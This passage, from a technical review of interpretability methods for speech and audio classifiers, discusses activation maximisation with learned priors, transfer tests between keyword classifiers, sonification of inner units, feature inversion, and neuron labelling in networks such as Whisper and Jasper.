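| From noise: first classifier gives the target word | 96.8% | 92.1% |
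| From noise: second classifier gives the target word | 7.6% | 67.5% |
| From noise: words with an average clarity rating above 1.5 out of 5 | 1 of 35 | 23 of 35 |
| From real speech: average clarity rating out of 5 | 3.58 | 2.97 |

Without a prior, the search almost always succeeded on the classifier whose gradients it followed, but it succeeded on the other only 7.6% of the time. That is only a little better than chance, which is one in 35, or 2.9%. The two classifiers had the same design and training recordings, and differed only in random aspects of training such as their initial weights. Most of what the unrestricted search found was therefore specific to one set of weights, and is weak evidence of what a network learns from thousands of people saying "left".

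Without the decoder, the search changed scattered spectrogram cells that seem random, but with it, the changes formed horizontal stripes that resemble formants.

Soomro and colleagues also mention that the search reached higher activations with the decoder than without it. The unrestricted search could in principle have produced any spectrogram that the decoder can, so its true maximum must be at least as high, but the search evidently stopped before reaching it. The speech-like inputs excite this network more than the speckled arrays do, so the speckled arrays are not the inputs that excite it most. This is modest evidence that the network responds more strongly to speech than to noise, but a longer or better-tuned search could overturn it.

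Something similar happened with a network that detects singing in music. In *GAN-based Generation and Automatic Selection of Explanations for Neural Networks*, Mishra, Stoller and colleagues (2019) searched the codes of a music generator for sounds that raised the detector's score, using 27 different settings. Their preferred setting took 100 steps and, in four examples, raised the score to between 2.96 and 6.1. With 1,000 steps, each ten times as large, scores went as high as 78, but the spectrograms were almost empty apart from peaks an order of magnitude stronger than in real music. Mishra and colleagues chose between settings by comparing the scores with those of the 50 real excerpts that scored highest, reasoning that a useful example should score about as high as real music. This is a sensible way to get realistic sounds, but it deliberately discards the highest-scoring inputs.

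A generator trained on real music produced the near-empty spectrograms, so a learned prior doesn't guarantee a realistic result. If the search pushes the code far outside the range used in the generator's training, the output can be as strange as anything from an unrestricted search. In the 2016 image experiment, Nguyen and colleagues kept each number in the code within a range measured on real photographs, which improved the pictures considerably. Soomro and colleagues report no such limit.

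### How clear the sounds were

Soomro and colleagues hired workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, to judge the sounds. The workers saw the intended word and rated how clear and audible each sound was, from 1 ("bad") to 5 ("excellent"). For the noise-to-class runs, five workers rated each sound, and there were three sounds per word from each method. The workers rated only sounds from successful searches.

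A score of 1.5 is a low threshold. A rating of 1 meant no trace of speech, and samples rated 2 ("poor") or higher should have contained some. A word exceeds 1.5 if slightly more than half of its ratings are 2 and the rest are 1. Even with the decoder, 12 of the 35 words did not exceed 1.5. The vocoder explains only part of the shortfall, since it capped ratings at around 4.

The decoder did worse than no prior when the search started from real speech. Soomro and colleagues attribute this to the autoencoder, which blurs a recording when it compresses and rebuilds it. Without the decoder, the program only adds some speckle to an already clear recording, so the listener still hears the original speaker. The real recording then acts as a prior. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) relies on the same effect in images, starting from a picture that already looks plausible because the search tends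 to settle at a nearby maximum that people can interpret. The 3.58 therefore mostly reflects how little the search had to change the recording, and it reveals very little about what the classifier responds to.

### The words that drifted

For the decoder's sounds, Soomro and colleagues also published a matrix of the second classifier's scores, with a row for each target word and a column for each possible answer. If the sounds transferred perfectly, all the scores would be on the diagonal. The diagonal scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.92. The outliers were "up", "tree" and "go", whose sounds the second classifier tended to assign to other words. A score of 0.12 is about four times what an equal split among 35 answers would give, but it means that most of the score went to other answers.

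"Tree" is unsurprising in this group because it sounds like "three", and classifiers also confuse the two on real recordings. De Andrade and colleagues found that their network often confused "tree" with "three" and "no" with "down", and that its accuracy was lowest on these words, at about 90%. *End-to-end Keyword Spotting using Xception-1d* (Vallés-Pérez, Gómez-Sanchis and colleagues, 2021) reports 95.85% accuracy on the 35 words, slightly above the 94.15% of four people who labelled about a thousand clips each. The network still had trouble with "three" and "tree", "follow" and "four", and "bed" and "bird".

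Other networks have trouble with different words. Two networks compared in *Temporal Feedback Convolutional Recurrent Neural Networks for Keyword Spotting* (Kim and Nam, 2019) tended to label "learn" as "left" or "nine", and "follow" as "forward". On an easier test with twelve possible answers, *Improving Pretrained YAMNet for Enhanced Speech Command Detection via Transfer Learning* (Lachenani, Kheddar and Ouldzmirli, 2025) reports scores of only 89.11% for "on" and 89.23% for "go", against 97.27% for "right".

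The three drifting words overlap only partly with the words that are hard in real recordings. "Tree" is a known problem and "go" has been one for at least one other network, but none of these papers singles out "up". "Follow", "bed" and "learn" also cause ordinary classifiers trouble, but Soomro and colleagues don't list them as outliers. Classifiers still get the hard words in real recordings right about nine times in ten, far above a score of 0.12. Ordinary confusability can't explain a drop of that size by itself, even allowing for a weaker classifier.

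The decoder may be partly to blame. The burst or hiss that separates "tree" from "three" is the kind of brief detail that a blurry reconstruction loses. Synthetic speech can lose it too. *LLM-Synth4KWS* (2025) describes a keyword spotter that was trained partly on synthetic speech and did poorly on these two words, possibly because the speech generator pronounced them almost identically. If the decoder also makes them sound almost identical, the first classifier may be separating them by a faint trace that the second does not use. To check this, one can pass real recordings of "tree" through the autoencoder without any optimisation and count how many the classifiers still label "tree". If many fail, the drift in the matrix is no evidence about how the classifier represents the word.

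### What the decoder supplied

Soomro and colleagues concluded that activation maximisation with a speech prior can begin to show how speech networks work, but the listening results only weakly support this. The workers knew the intended word before they judged a sound, and people who know what to listen for can find a word in a very unclear recording. The workers also rated clarity, so a sound that resembled "no" could score well under the label "go". A recognition test would have withheld the label and asked which word they heard.

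Any vocoder or learned prior can add speech-like features that the classifier did not require. Here, the formant-like stripes and the audible voice may come entirely from the decoder and the vocoder, since *Adversarial Audio Synthesis* (2018) showed with one-second clips that a generator can produce speech-like sound without any keyword classifier.

The 2019 survey of feature visualisation by Nguyen and colleagues gives a way to state the problem exactly. It treats activation maximisation with a prior as a search for inputs that are probable under

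$$p(x \mid y) \propto p(x)\, p(y \mid x)$$

where $p(x)$ is the prior's estimate of how natural the input is and $p(y \mid x)$ is the classifier's probability for the target word. Suppose the classifier gives "yes" a probability of 0.99 for a certain hiss and 0.95 for a recording of the word, while the prior rates the recording as a thousand times more natural. The product is about 960 times larger for the recording, so the search would settle on the spoken word even though the classifier prefers the hiss.

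*Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, arranges methods on a scale from no constraint, which gives adversarial examples, to picking examples from the dataset. Learned priors are strong constraints, near the dataset end. They give the most realistic results, but it may be unclear which parts came from the network under study.

The transfer test is a good reply to part of this objection. The prior can explain why the result sounds like speech, but not why it is so often the target word. The test involved no listeners and no vocoder, and the decoder had no information about which word the search was targeting. An unoptimised random code would produce that word only about one time in 35, so the rise to 67.5% agreement had to come through the first classifier's gradient.

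The 67.5% is best judged against how often the two classifiers agree on real recordings, because decoded spectrograms resemble the recordings that both trained on, and two classifiers will usually agree on inputs of that kind. If the second classifier was as accurate as the first, it mislabels 17.25% of real recordings. Even if the first classifier gets all of those right, the second is still right on 79% of the recordings that the first gets right. For the decoder's sounds, the corresponding figure is at most 73% (67.5 divided by 92.1), so the synthesised words carry over from one network to the other less reliably than real words do.

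Transfer also does not show which part of the word the classifier uses. A classifier might recognise "stop" only by its opening "st", which no other word in the collection has. The search would then look for codes that produce a hiss, a short silence and a burst. In the decoder's training recordings, that opening was nearly always followed by the rest of "stop", so the decoder would probably add the vowel and the final "p". Listeners would hear the whole word and the second classifier would accept it, although the first had used only the opening.

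The 2016 image experiment included a control for this kind of problem. Nguyen and colleagues trained new classifiers in which half the classes contained photographs that had been cut into quarters and shuffled, had their colour channels swapped, or been blurred. They then visualised these classes with the same generator, which had been trained on normal photographs. The results showed cut-up objects, false colours and washed-out detail, so the generator had not simply made everything look like a normal photograph. In speech, one could train a classifier on words with their two halves swapped and see whether the synthesised sounds are swapped too. Soomro and colleagues report no control of this kind, though their decoder needs it more than the image generator did. The decoder was trained on recordings of 35 words, whereas the image generator was trained on about 1.3 million photographs in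 1,000 classes and had far more material from which to build something unusual.

A flexible prior can even show that a network doesn't need a cue we would expect it to use. The 2019 survey describes a search for pictures that would make a captioning network write "A bird is sitting on a branch". The pictures showed branches but no birds. The researchers then erased the bird from a real photograph, and the network's caption still mentioned one. A decoder that could produce "st" without "op" might also reveal that a classifier for "stop" relies on "st" alone. Nobody has established whether the decoder of Soomro and colleagues could do that.

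Mishra and colleagues ran two searches from the same random code, one to raise the singing detector's score and one to lower it. Both results came from the same generator and starting point, so a consistent difference between them must reflect the detector. This removes much of the doubt about whether the detector or the generator is responsible for a feature of the sound, without any retraining. The high-scoring examples had stronger harmonics, few drum hits and little energy below the range of the voice, while the low-scoring ones had more drums and bass. They confirmed this only by informal listening and left a proper listening test for later. A keyword version could push one code towards "tree" and then towards "three", and check whether the difference lies in the first consonant.

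Soomro and colleagues also used their method to try to explain the classifier's mistakes, but their evidence doesn't support their conclusion. They encoded test recordings, including misclassified ones, pushed the codes towards the correct words, and plotted them on a two-dimensional map. Codes for the same word moved in the same direction whoever was speaking, which they took as strong evidence that differences between speakers had caused many of the errors. But the search's only goal was the correct word, so it would move codes for the same word together whether the original mistake came from the speaker's voice, a bad microphone or a wrong label.

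### Newer priors

No one seems to have published a replication of the 2019 experiment on keywords. A blog post by shinshoji01, in *Results*, applies the same idea to networks that recognise emotion in speech, using a generator as the prior. It includes sounds but no measurements. Researchers could now repeat the 2019 experiment with a classifier that makes far fewer errors. This might give clearer sounds, because more accurate networks tended to produce better pictures in the 2016 image experiment.

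A better generator alone would make the results sound more convincing, but it would also make it harder to tell whether the classifier or the generator was responsible for them. *Beyond Hierarchical Alignment* (2026) has a more useful design, developed for images. It reconstructs the same target pictures in three ways, each time from features predicted from recordings of brain activity. The first version adjusts pixels directly. The second fits a generator that starts with random weights, so it favours certain kinds of pattern but has learned nothing from photographs. The third uses a diffusion model trained on real images. Anything that appears only in the third version probably comes partly from those images. The same comparison with a keyword classifier would separate the smoothness that any decoder imposes from the speech that a trained one has learned.

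## Sounds synthesised and reconstructed from inner layers

A sound that raises a keyword network's final score reveals little about the network's intermediate steps. Researchers have made inner units and layers audible in two ways. Some use activation maximisation to synthesise a sound that would strongly activate an inner unit, whether or not that sound occurs in real life. Others feed the network a real recording and convert all or part of an inner layer's activity back into sound, which shows what remains of the recording at that layer.

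### Optimising a sound for an inner unit

The study closest to keyword spotting is *Raw Waveform-based Audio Classification Using Sample-level CNN Architectures*, whose speech network was trained on Speech Commands and classified 84% of test clips correctly. Its optimised snippets of 729 samples last 46 milliseconds, long enough for part of a vowel but far too short for a word. This length matches the network's first six layers, each of which shortens its input threefold ($3^6 = 729$). The same optimisation on networks for music and for traffic sounds gave different spectra. The music network had more filters that responded to low frequencies than the speech network did, and the traffic network's filters had the simplest patterns. Training on words therefore affects which frequencies the filters cover.

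Krug and Stober (2020), in *Gradient-Adjusted Neuron Activation Profiles for Comprehensive Introspection of Convolutional Speech Recognition Models*, got recognisable speech features by first finding the units that respond to a given phoneme. Their network has 11 convolutional layers and predicts letters from 128-band mel spectrograms. For the phoneme /AE/, the vowel of "cat", they aligned many recordings at the moment that mattered most for the predicted letter. To get each unit's gradient-adjusted activation profile, they averaged its activation around that moment, subtracted its average over the whole dataset, and scaled down the parts that hardly affected the prediction. A large profile means the unit responds to /AE/ much more, or much less, than to speech in general.

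They then took the five units with the largest profiles and searched for a single spectrogram to suit them all, by minimising

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{n:\,r_n>0} a_n + \sum_{n:\,r_n<0} a_n$$

Here $a_n$ is the activation of unit $n$ at one moment, and $r_n$ is positive if /AE/ excites the unit and negative if /AE/ suppresses it. The search started from very faint noise, took 16 steps, and penalised large values. In the second layer, it produced a spectrogram with peaks near 700 and 1,900 hertz, the first two formants of this vowel. Krug and Stober had used recordings to choose the units, but the search used neither recordings nor a model of speech, so the formants must come from the network's weights. This result is therefore easier to interpret than the sounds of Soomro and colleagues, whose formants could have come from a decoder trained on speech.

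For the consonant /T/, the optimised spectrogram has several quick drops from high to low energy, although a spoken "t" has only one. None of the five units peaked twice in its average response to real recordings, so Krug and Stober think the repeats relate to detecting the burst in different contexts. The search doesn't fix when the sound occurs, so the best input can include a burst at every position that suits one of the units. In deeper layers this led to repetitive patterns that differed between phonemes but looked unnatural, and Krug and Stober left them out of the paper. They note that stronger regularisation might tidy the patterns but could also be misleading.

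The readable spectrograms come from layer 2, which does not yet sort sounds into phonemes. When Krug and Stober clustered phonemes by their profiles, the clusters matched phonetic categories only from layer 10 onwards. The two formants in layer 2 show that the network detects a useful cue early, but it may not identify the vowel there.

Krug and Stober published only spectrograms, but Trenaman produced sounds and described the work in a 2021 blog post, *Rough experiments in feature audiation*. Trenaman used wav2vec 2.0, which Facebook trained on 53,000 hours of untranscribed speech by hiding parts of each recording and having the network predict them from the rest. The network converts every 20 milliseconds of audio into 768 numbers and has no output for any particular word. Trenaman's procedure has four steps.

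1. Draw a random number for each frequency.
2. Divide each number by its frequency.
3. Apply the inverse Fourier transform to get a waveform.
4. Shift the waveform slightly in time and add a little noise.

The program then runs the waveform through the network, adjusts the numbers from step 1 to raise the chosen activation, and repeats the other steps. Step 4 is the jitter used for images, with noise added. Step 2 favours low frequencies, which usually carry more of the energy in natural sounds. If $c$ is the adjustable number for frequency $f$, the strength of that frequency in the sound is $A = c/f$, and a plain gradient step of size $\epsilon$ changes it by

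$$\Delta A = \frac{\epsilon}{f^2}\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial A}$$

A component at 200 hertz therefore changes 400 times as much as one at 4,000 hertz when their gradients are equal. Trenaman found that optimising frequencies this way worked better than optimising the waveform directly. But the scaling makes it harder for the search to produce a high-pitched hiss like the "s" of "yes".

Trenaman tried two targets. The first was a single unit at a single moment, with penalties on neighbouring units and on sound at other times. For early layers of the transformer (the main part of wav2vec 2.0), this produced faintly speech-like sounds, which Trenaman guessed might represent phonemes or aspects of phonemes. The second was a whole channel, meaning the same unit at every moment. This produced chaotic sounds with repeating features and an eerie or comical human quality, similar to the abstract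 textures that channel optimisation produces in image networks.

These are one person's impressions, with no listening test. There was also no comparison with a network that has random weights, so the speech-like quality could come partly from the emphasis on low frequencies. The single-unit target also discourages sound at other moments, so it would be unlikely to produce a word even for a unit that responds to one. Trenaman listed complete words as a goal for future work.

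Nustede and Anemüller (2023), in *Exploring Visualization Techniques for Interpretable Learning in Speech Enhancement Deep Neural Networks*, adapted activation maximisation to a network that removes noise from speech. The network's feature maps and optimised inputs suggest that its encoder splits the sound into distinct acoustic features and its decoder combines them into a cleaned spectrogram. In another study of such a network, they estimated how much speech and how much noise contributed to each filter's output. Filters that responded mainly to speech were the most common kind in almost every layer, but the balance of speech and noise in a filter's output changed from one utterance to the next. If filters in keyword networks vary in the same way, a single optimised sound cannot fully describe a filter.

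No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have optimised a sound for an inner unit. Recent research on audio units has mostly used other methods. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) and *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* (2026) characterise units by the recordings that activate them. *Enhancing How Large Audio-Language Models Hear* (2026) compares each unit's response to a recording with its response to matched noise.

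### Rebuilding a recording from one layer

Feature inversion starts with a recording $x$ and the activity $\Phi_L(x)$ that it causes in layer $L$. A common method is to train a second network, the inverter $G$, to recover many recordings from their activity by minimising

$$\sum_i \big\| x_i - G(\Phi_L(x_i)) \big\|^2$$

The best possible inverter returns the average of all the recordings that cause the same activity in a layer. If the layer responds identically to "yes" in a high voice and in a low one, the inverter returns a blend of the two. Reconstructions are therefore blurry, and the blur shows which differences the layer ignores.

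In a network where each layer receives input only from the one before, information lost in one layer can't reach later ones. If a recording of "tree" and one of "three" cause exactly the same activity in some layer, the network must give both the same label. But a detail that survives, such as the speaker's accent, may have no influence on the label. And a detail missing from the reconstruction could still be in the layer if the inverter failed to extract it. A good inverter can therefore help rule out a cue, but it can't establish that the network relies on one.

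Li, Yuan and Lee (2019), in *What does a network layer hear?*, applied inversion to speech recognisers and listened to the results. One recogniser had four convolutional layers followed by five LSTM layers, which carry information forwards and backwards along the recording. The inverters worked on one time slice of activity at a time, so they couldn't use neighbouring slices to fill in a sound, and the Griffin-Lim algorithm supplied the phases. Li and colleagues measured how much of the speaker's voice remained with a speaker-verification system, which judges whether two recordings come from the same person. They report its equal error rate, which is the error rate at the setting where false acceptances and false rejections are equally frequent. Guessing gives 50%, and the system's rate on the original recordings was 3.34%.

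| Layer inverted | Clean speech, recogniser trained with noise | Noisy speech, recogniser trained with noise | Noisy speech, recogniser trained without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional 1 | 4.4% | 9.8% | 9.9% |
| Convolutional 4 | 7.2% | 13.9% | 15.0% |
| LSTM 1 | 16.5% | 20.9% | 24.0% |
| LSTM 3 | 30.0% | 30.5% | 36.8% |
| LSTM 5 | 48.1% | 47.4% | 47.5% |

In the noisy recordings, the speech was 10 decibels stronger than the noise. The convolutional layers preserve most of the voice, but by the last LSTM layer the system performs little better than chance. People asked to match reconstructions by speaker also did well up to the first LSTM layer and much worse after it. For the recogniser trained with noise, the noise makes almost no difference by the third LSTM layer (30.0% against 30.5%). In one example with piano music in the background, the first LSTM layer of that recogniser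 removed most of the piano, while the other recogniser preserved it at that layer.

A keyword spotter should also discard the voice and the piano while preserving the words. However, Li and colleagues used a computed measure of intelligibility rather than asking listeners which words they heard. This measure fell with depth, which they attributed to the loss of the voice. Their best recogniser had a word error rate of 22.5% on clean speech, so the last layer must still contain enough information to identify most words, even if the words are hard to understand in the reconstructions.

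In *Understanding a Deep Machine Listening Model through Feature Inversion*, Mishra, Sturm and Dixon (2018) inverted every layer of a network that decides whether 1.6 seconds of music contains singing. Their inverters also had to reproduce the activity the original excerpt caused in one of the network's layers, which reduces the blur. They measured error as the distance between an excerpt and its reconstruction, divided by the average distance between two excerpts, so an error of 1 means the reconstruction is as far from the original as an unrelated excerpt typically is.

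The reconstruction error was smallest for the first layers, whose reconstructions look almost identical to the input, and largest for the last hidden layer. It rose by about 15% where the network reduces 4,928 numbers to 256. The deepest convolutional layer still preserved harmonics and the timing of notes, but the last hidden layer, which has 64 numbers, preserved neither. Its reconstructions mostly had energy at high frequencies if the excerpt contained singing and at low frequencies if it did not. Mishra and colleagues concluded that this layer had learned the decision itself. They examined only spectrograms and left converting them to sound for later.

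Inverting the last layer of a good keyword network would probably give a similar result. If that layer contained little more than the label, the inverter would return something like the average "yes" in its training data. A listener might well recognise the word in that sound even if the network had used only part of the word, as in the earlier example of "stop".

Churchman (2015), in *Reconstructing Speech Input from Convolutional Neural Network Activity*, tested whether a speech network preserves speech better than other sounds. The network classified short clips of single speech sounds with 62.6% accuracy. One reconstruction method adjusts an input by gradient steps until the network's activity matches its activity for the original sound. Churchman correlated the reconstructed waveform with the original. An average speech waveform scores 0.12 against real ones, so a useful reconstruction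 should do better. Speech sounds stayed above 0.12 at every depth tested, while artificial chirps (tones that sweep in pitch) fell below it from the third layer onwards. This method uses no learned decoder, so the difference can't come from a decoder trained on speech. But Churchman used only one example of each of 48 speech sounds, and chirps may be harder to reconstruct.

The speech reconstructions were also smeared out in time and, from the third layer on, far quieter than the originals. Churchman inferred that the network is insensitive to how loud a speech sound is and how long it lasts. The gradient method's penalty on large values could have made its reconstructions quieter, but the trained decoders had no such penalty and their reconstructions were also quiet.

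### Tracing one feature back through the network

Inversion usually uses the activity of a whole layer. Researchers sometimes use transposed convolution to isolate a single filter. They run a recording through the network, set all activity in the chosen layer to zero except that filter's, and work back towards the input layer by layer. Each remaining activation adds a copy of its filter's weights, multiplied by the activation, at the position it came from, and overlapping copies are summed. At a pooling layer, they put the largest value in each block back in its original position and fill the rest of the block with zeros.

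In *Explaining Deep Convolutional Neural Networks on Music Classification* (2016), Choi, Fazekas and Sandler reconstructed sounds from the inner layers of a network that sorts four-second clips into ballad, dance and hip-hop with 75% accuracy. The method gives a spectrogram, which they converted into sound using the phases of the original recording. They call this process auralisation, and tried it on excerpts from a Bach piano piece, two pop songs and a track by the rapper Eminem.

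| Layer | Area of the spectrogram that one unit covers | What the features brought out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93 ms × 86 Hz | The onsets of notes |
| 2 | 162 ms × 151 Hz | Cleaner onsets, bass notes, harmonics |
| 3 | 302 ms × 280 Hz | Onsets of voices and piano but not cymbals, kick drum |
| 4 | 580 ms × 538 Hz | Harmonic textures, harder to name |
| 5 | 1,137 ms × 1,270 Hz | Textures that combine rhythm and harmony |

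One feature in layer 5 was inactive for the hip-hop track, so it may help the network to recognise that genre. Choi and colleagues also fed the network 224 artificial signals that varied in instrument, chord and key, and measured how similar each feature's reconstructions stayed as these changed. In layer 1, changing the instrument made the largest difference, but by layer 5 the features were fairly robust to all three kinds of change. Listening does not make every feature easy to interpret, as Choi and colleagues had admitted in 2015.

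The kick drum reconstructed from layer 3 had very good audio quality, partly because the reconstruction reuses the original phases and the positions of the largest values from every pooling layer. Churchman tested how much those positions reveal by building a decoder that used them, then setting all the weights in its first layer to zero to block the encoded activity. The decoder still produced a good reconstruction of the input. Without the positions, this no longer happened. An auralised feature is therefore best understood as a filtered version of the original recording, and its clarity is weak evidence of how much detail the layer preserves.

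*Interpreting Intermediate Feature Representations of Raw-Waveform Deep CNNs by Sonification* (Yadav, 2022) avoided the borrowed phases by using networks that take raw waveforms, so the backward pass ends in a playable sound. The method still needs the pooling positions. Yadav compared two versions of a network with 11 convolutional layers, both trained on a large collection of everyday sounds. One learned from labels, and the other learned without them through contrastive training, which teaches a network to give similar codes to two segments of the same clip and different codes to segments of different clips.

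In the version trained with labels, layers 3 to 7 gave the clearest sounds, including a dentist's drill and a buzzing insect. Layers 8 to 11 gave mostly high-frequency noise. The contrastive version produced recognisable sounds down to the last layer, including newsreaders and a rap track with its background music removed. Yadav also computed the coherence between each reconstruction and its original, which measures how closely two signals correspond at each frequency. Coherence fell with depth in both versions, but much faster in the one trained with labels. Both versions used the same kind of backward pass, so the method alone can't account for the noise in the deeper layers.

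Yadav then tested whether the reconstructed sounds matter to the network by subtracting them from the recordings. Accuracy on a set of sound events dropped sharply. But the program had first scaled each reconstruction to the same peak level as its recording, and subtracting any sound that loud might reduce accuracy by a similar amount. A fair control would subtract an equally loud sound obtained from an inactive filter or another recording.

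Yadav's experiments on Speech Commands suggest that the feature for newsreaders has little to do with individual words. A simple classifier added to the unchanged contrastive network identified the 35 words with only 29.5% accuracy, and one added to the network trained on labels reached 36.0%. When Yadav retrained the whole contrastive network on the words, accuracy rose to 93.4%. That retrained network is more likely to contain features that distinguish words, but Yadav made the sounds from the versions trained on everyday sounds.

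### Depth in sound and in pictures

Image networks typically respond to edges in their first layer, to textures and simple shapes in the next few, and to objects such as faces or cars near the end. Sound networks start in a similar way. In the music network of Choi and colleagues, the first layer detects vertical edges (the onsets of notes) and horizontal edges (steady tones). Diagonal edges are uncommon because few musical sounds glide in frequency. Formants do glide, as at the start of "yes", so a keyword network is more likely to learn diagonal patterns. A network that takes raw waveforms has to learn to separate frequencies first. *Sample-level Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Music Auto-tagging Using Raw Waveforms* (2017) found only three frequency bands in the first layer of such a network, because filters three samples long can't separate more.

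The depth at which a feature appears also depends on the shape of the filters. The two formants of /AE/ lie about 1,200 hertz apart. In the music network, only a unit in layer 5 covers a wide enough range of frequencies to respond to both. Krug and Stober's filters span all frequencies and slide only along time, so a unit can respond to both formants in layer 2. A keyword spotter with small square filters would probably need more layers to do the same.

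These audio networks resemble image networks less near the output. The deepest features in the music network are textures, and the last hidden layer of the singing detector preserves little beyond whether singing is present. Mishra and colleagues describe earlier work on the image classifier AlexNet, in which even reconstructions from the last layers contain recognisable parts of objects, such as an animal's face, at several positions and sizes. The tasks may explain much of this difference. AlexNet distinguishes 1,000 classes while the singing detector distinguishes two, and musical genre depends more on texture than on any single event. A spoken word is more like an object because its parts must occur in a particular order, so a keyword network might have word-like units in its deep layers.

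Nobody seems to have published a sound synthesised for an inner unit that listeners recognise as a whole word. An easier experiment would be to take recordings of "tree" that a keyword network labels "three" and reconstruct the sound from each layer. If the burst of the "t" disappeared in an early layer, the network would have lost the cue before it could use it. If the burst survived to the last layer, the mistake would more likely come from how the network weighs it.

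## Listening to the recordings that excite a unit

Most current research on the inner units of audio networks relies on maximally activating examples. A program ranks recordings by the highest activation a unit reaches in each, and a person listens to the top 10 or 20 and tries to say what they have in common.

A unit's activation peaks at a particular moment in a recording, so the listener can concentrate on the fraction of a second around it. If the peak falls during an "s" in all the clips that excite the unit most, the unit probably responds to "s" or to something that usually comes with it.

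### From phonemes to longer words

Jasper is a speech recogniser whose main part has ten blocks of five convolutional layers. For each short slice of time, it outputs a probability for every letter. For each feature in each layer, researchers took the 20 half-second segments of speech that excited the feature most and counted the words and phonemes in them.

In the early layers, many of these lists had a phoneme in common. One feature's segments mostly contained the vowel /o/, and most of the speakers were men. Other early features also responded mainly to one gender, which the researchers defined as at least 19 out of 20 segments, or more than 90%. If a feature's response did not depend on gender, this would happen by chance about once in 25,000 features in a collection with equal numbers of men and women, and less than 1% of the time in one with 70% men. The share of such features was high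 in early layers and fell with depth.

A list of top segments can therefore mix two causes, the phoneme and the voice. To separate them, the researchers ranked words instead of segments. For each word $w$, they averaged the feature's activation over all the speakers who said it:

$$\bar a(w) = \frac{1}{N_w}\sum_{s=1}^{N_w} a(x_{w,s})$$

Here $x_{w,s}$ is speaker $s$ saying the word and $N_w$ is the number of speakers. Averaging over speakers prevents one deep voice from putting a word at the top of the list. This works only if each word has a similar mix of speakers, since a word recorded mostly by men would still rank high for a feature that responds more strongly to men's voices.

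The words on the lists had more phonemes on average in deeper layers. A feature that responded to a single phoneme would pick out short and long words alike, so the increase suggests that deeper features respond to combinations of phonemes, and some perhaps to whole words. Each segment lasts only half a second, so it may not hold all of a long word. A list of common words can also mislead, because some words are common in any sample of speech.

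Deep layers may still encode the speaker's gender despite the fall in male and female features. In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) studied Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that sees only one layer's activity, to tell male speakers from female ones. At layer 25 of the 32 in Whisper's encoder (the half that processes the audio), the probe was right 94.6% of the time. Jasper and Whisper are different networks, so the results don't conflict directly. But a layer can hold information spread over many units without any single unit responding mainly to it, and listening to one unit at a time would miss this.

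### A unit for "sh", "ch" and "j"

In *Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper*, EllenaR (2023) applied the same method to 10,000 two-second clips, using the smallest version of Whisper, which has 39 million weights and four encoder layers. EllenaR raised the volume around the moment of highest activation to make the relevant sound easier to pick out.

Of the first 50 neurons in the third layer, 40 received a label. Most of the labels were speech sounds such as "m", "w", "th" and "p", but two were for noise and one was for a microphone turning on. Several labels occurred more than once. Three neurons, for example, responded to "w". A few neurons in the fourth layer seemed to respond to longer pieces, such as "said" or "way/wait". EllenaR found nothing that a listener could name in the first two layers and guessed that the neurons there respond to frequency patterns.

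One neuron in the third layer seemed at first to respond only to the phoneme "sh". EllenaR then listened to clips that activated it more weakly and found that it also responded to "ch" and "j". Another neuron responded to both "c" and "g". Researchers call units that respond to more than one thing polysemantic.

However, each of these two neurons responds to sounds that are closely related. The tongue makes the hiss in "sh", "ch" and "j" in nearly the same place. A "ch" begins with a complete closure, like a "t", and a "j" is a "ch" with the vocal folds vibrating. Hard "c" and hard "g" also differ mainly in whether the vocal folds vibrate. The first neuron could therefore be a detector for one kind of hiss that responds most strongly to "sh".

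The activation of such a neuron doesn't identify the phoneme, which matters for confusable words. A mumbled "sh" and a clear "ch" could produce the same value, so a later layer that used only this neuron couldn't distinguish "sheep" from "cheap" or "jeep". It would need input from another unit, such as one that responds to the closure at the start of "ch". If noise hid that closure, the network would tend to confuse these words, as many people would.

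EllenaR found a similar pattern in Whisper's decoder, the half that writes the transcript. The decoder represents each word, or piece of a word, as a vector of numbers. The vector for "rug" lies close to those for "lug", "mug" and "tug". Whisper also uses these vectors to score possible next words:

$$z_w = e_w \cdot r$$

where $e_w$ is the vector for word $w$ and $r$ is the decoder's current state. If two words have similar vectors, any state that gives one a high score tends to give the other a high score too. This is useful in a recogniser, because a recording that sounds like "rug" may well be somebody saying "mug".

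The two findings suggest that the words a network is likely to confuse will often sound alike to people too. This evidence is only indirect, though, because EllenaR didn't count how often Whisper confused the words. Words with related meanings also lie close together in the decoder, so sound explains only part of the arrangement. A keyword spotter chooses between only a few words, so it may never learn that "rug" and "mug" sound alike.

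The top clips for a decoder neuron do not always share a sound. For one neuron, they included "I'm a steak", "cheese", "this salad" and "after dinner". These have no phoneme pattern in common, and the neuron evidently responds to food as a topic. In a collection with only one food word, the neuron would look like a detector for that word.

### Letting a language model write the labels

Listening to 20 clips for each of several thousand units takes a long time, so researchers have automated the process. *AND* (Wu, Lin and Weng, 2024) presents a system called audio network dissection. A captioning model describes every recording, and a language model summarises what the descriptions of the recordings that excite a neuron most have in common. The system does the same for the recordings that excite the neuron least, and deletes any point that occurs in both summaries. For example, if all the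 recordings are clear, the system deletes "clear sound" because it doesn't help explain what excites the neuron.

Wu and colleagues tested the system on networks that recognise 50 everyday sounds, such as a cow or pouring water. Each unit in the last layer corresponds to one of these sounds, so the right label is known. For the most accurate network, a version of the system that matches captions to a list of possible labels named all 50 units correctly. For two less accurate networks, it named 76% and 58% of the units correctly.

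Units in the middle layers have no known correct label, and the labels they were given were hard to judge. A small trial with paid workers gave unsatisfactory results, probably because most people find it hard to put into words what a group of sounds has in common. Wu and colleagues, who had built the system, then rated the summaries for 120 neurons themselves, with five recordings for each. The average accuracy rating was a moderate 3.49 out of 5.

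They also removed the neurons whose labels mentioned a given sound and measured the effect on the network's scores. In the most accurate network, scores fell by an average of 10.73 for recordings of that sound and 6.83 for other recordings. Removing about the same number of neurons at random reduced both by about 13.5. The labels therefore identified neurons that matter more for one sound than for others, but because each removal involved about 2,800 neurons, the result provides little evidence about whether any particular label was right.

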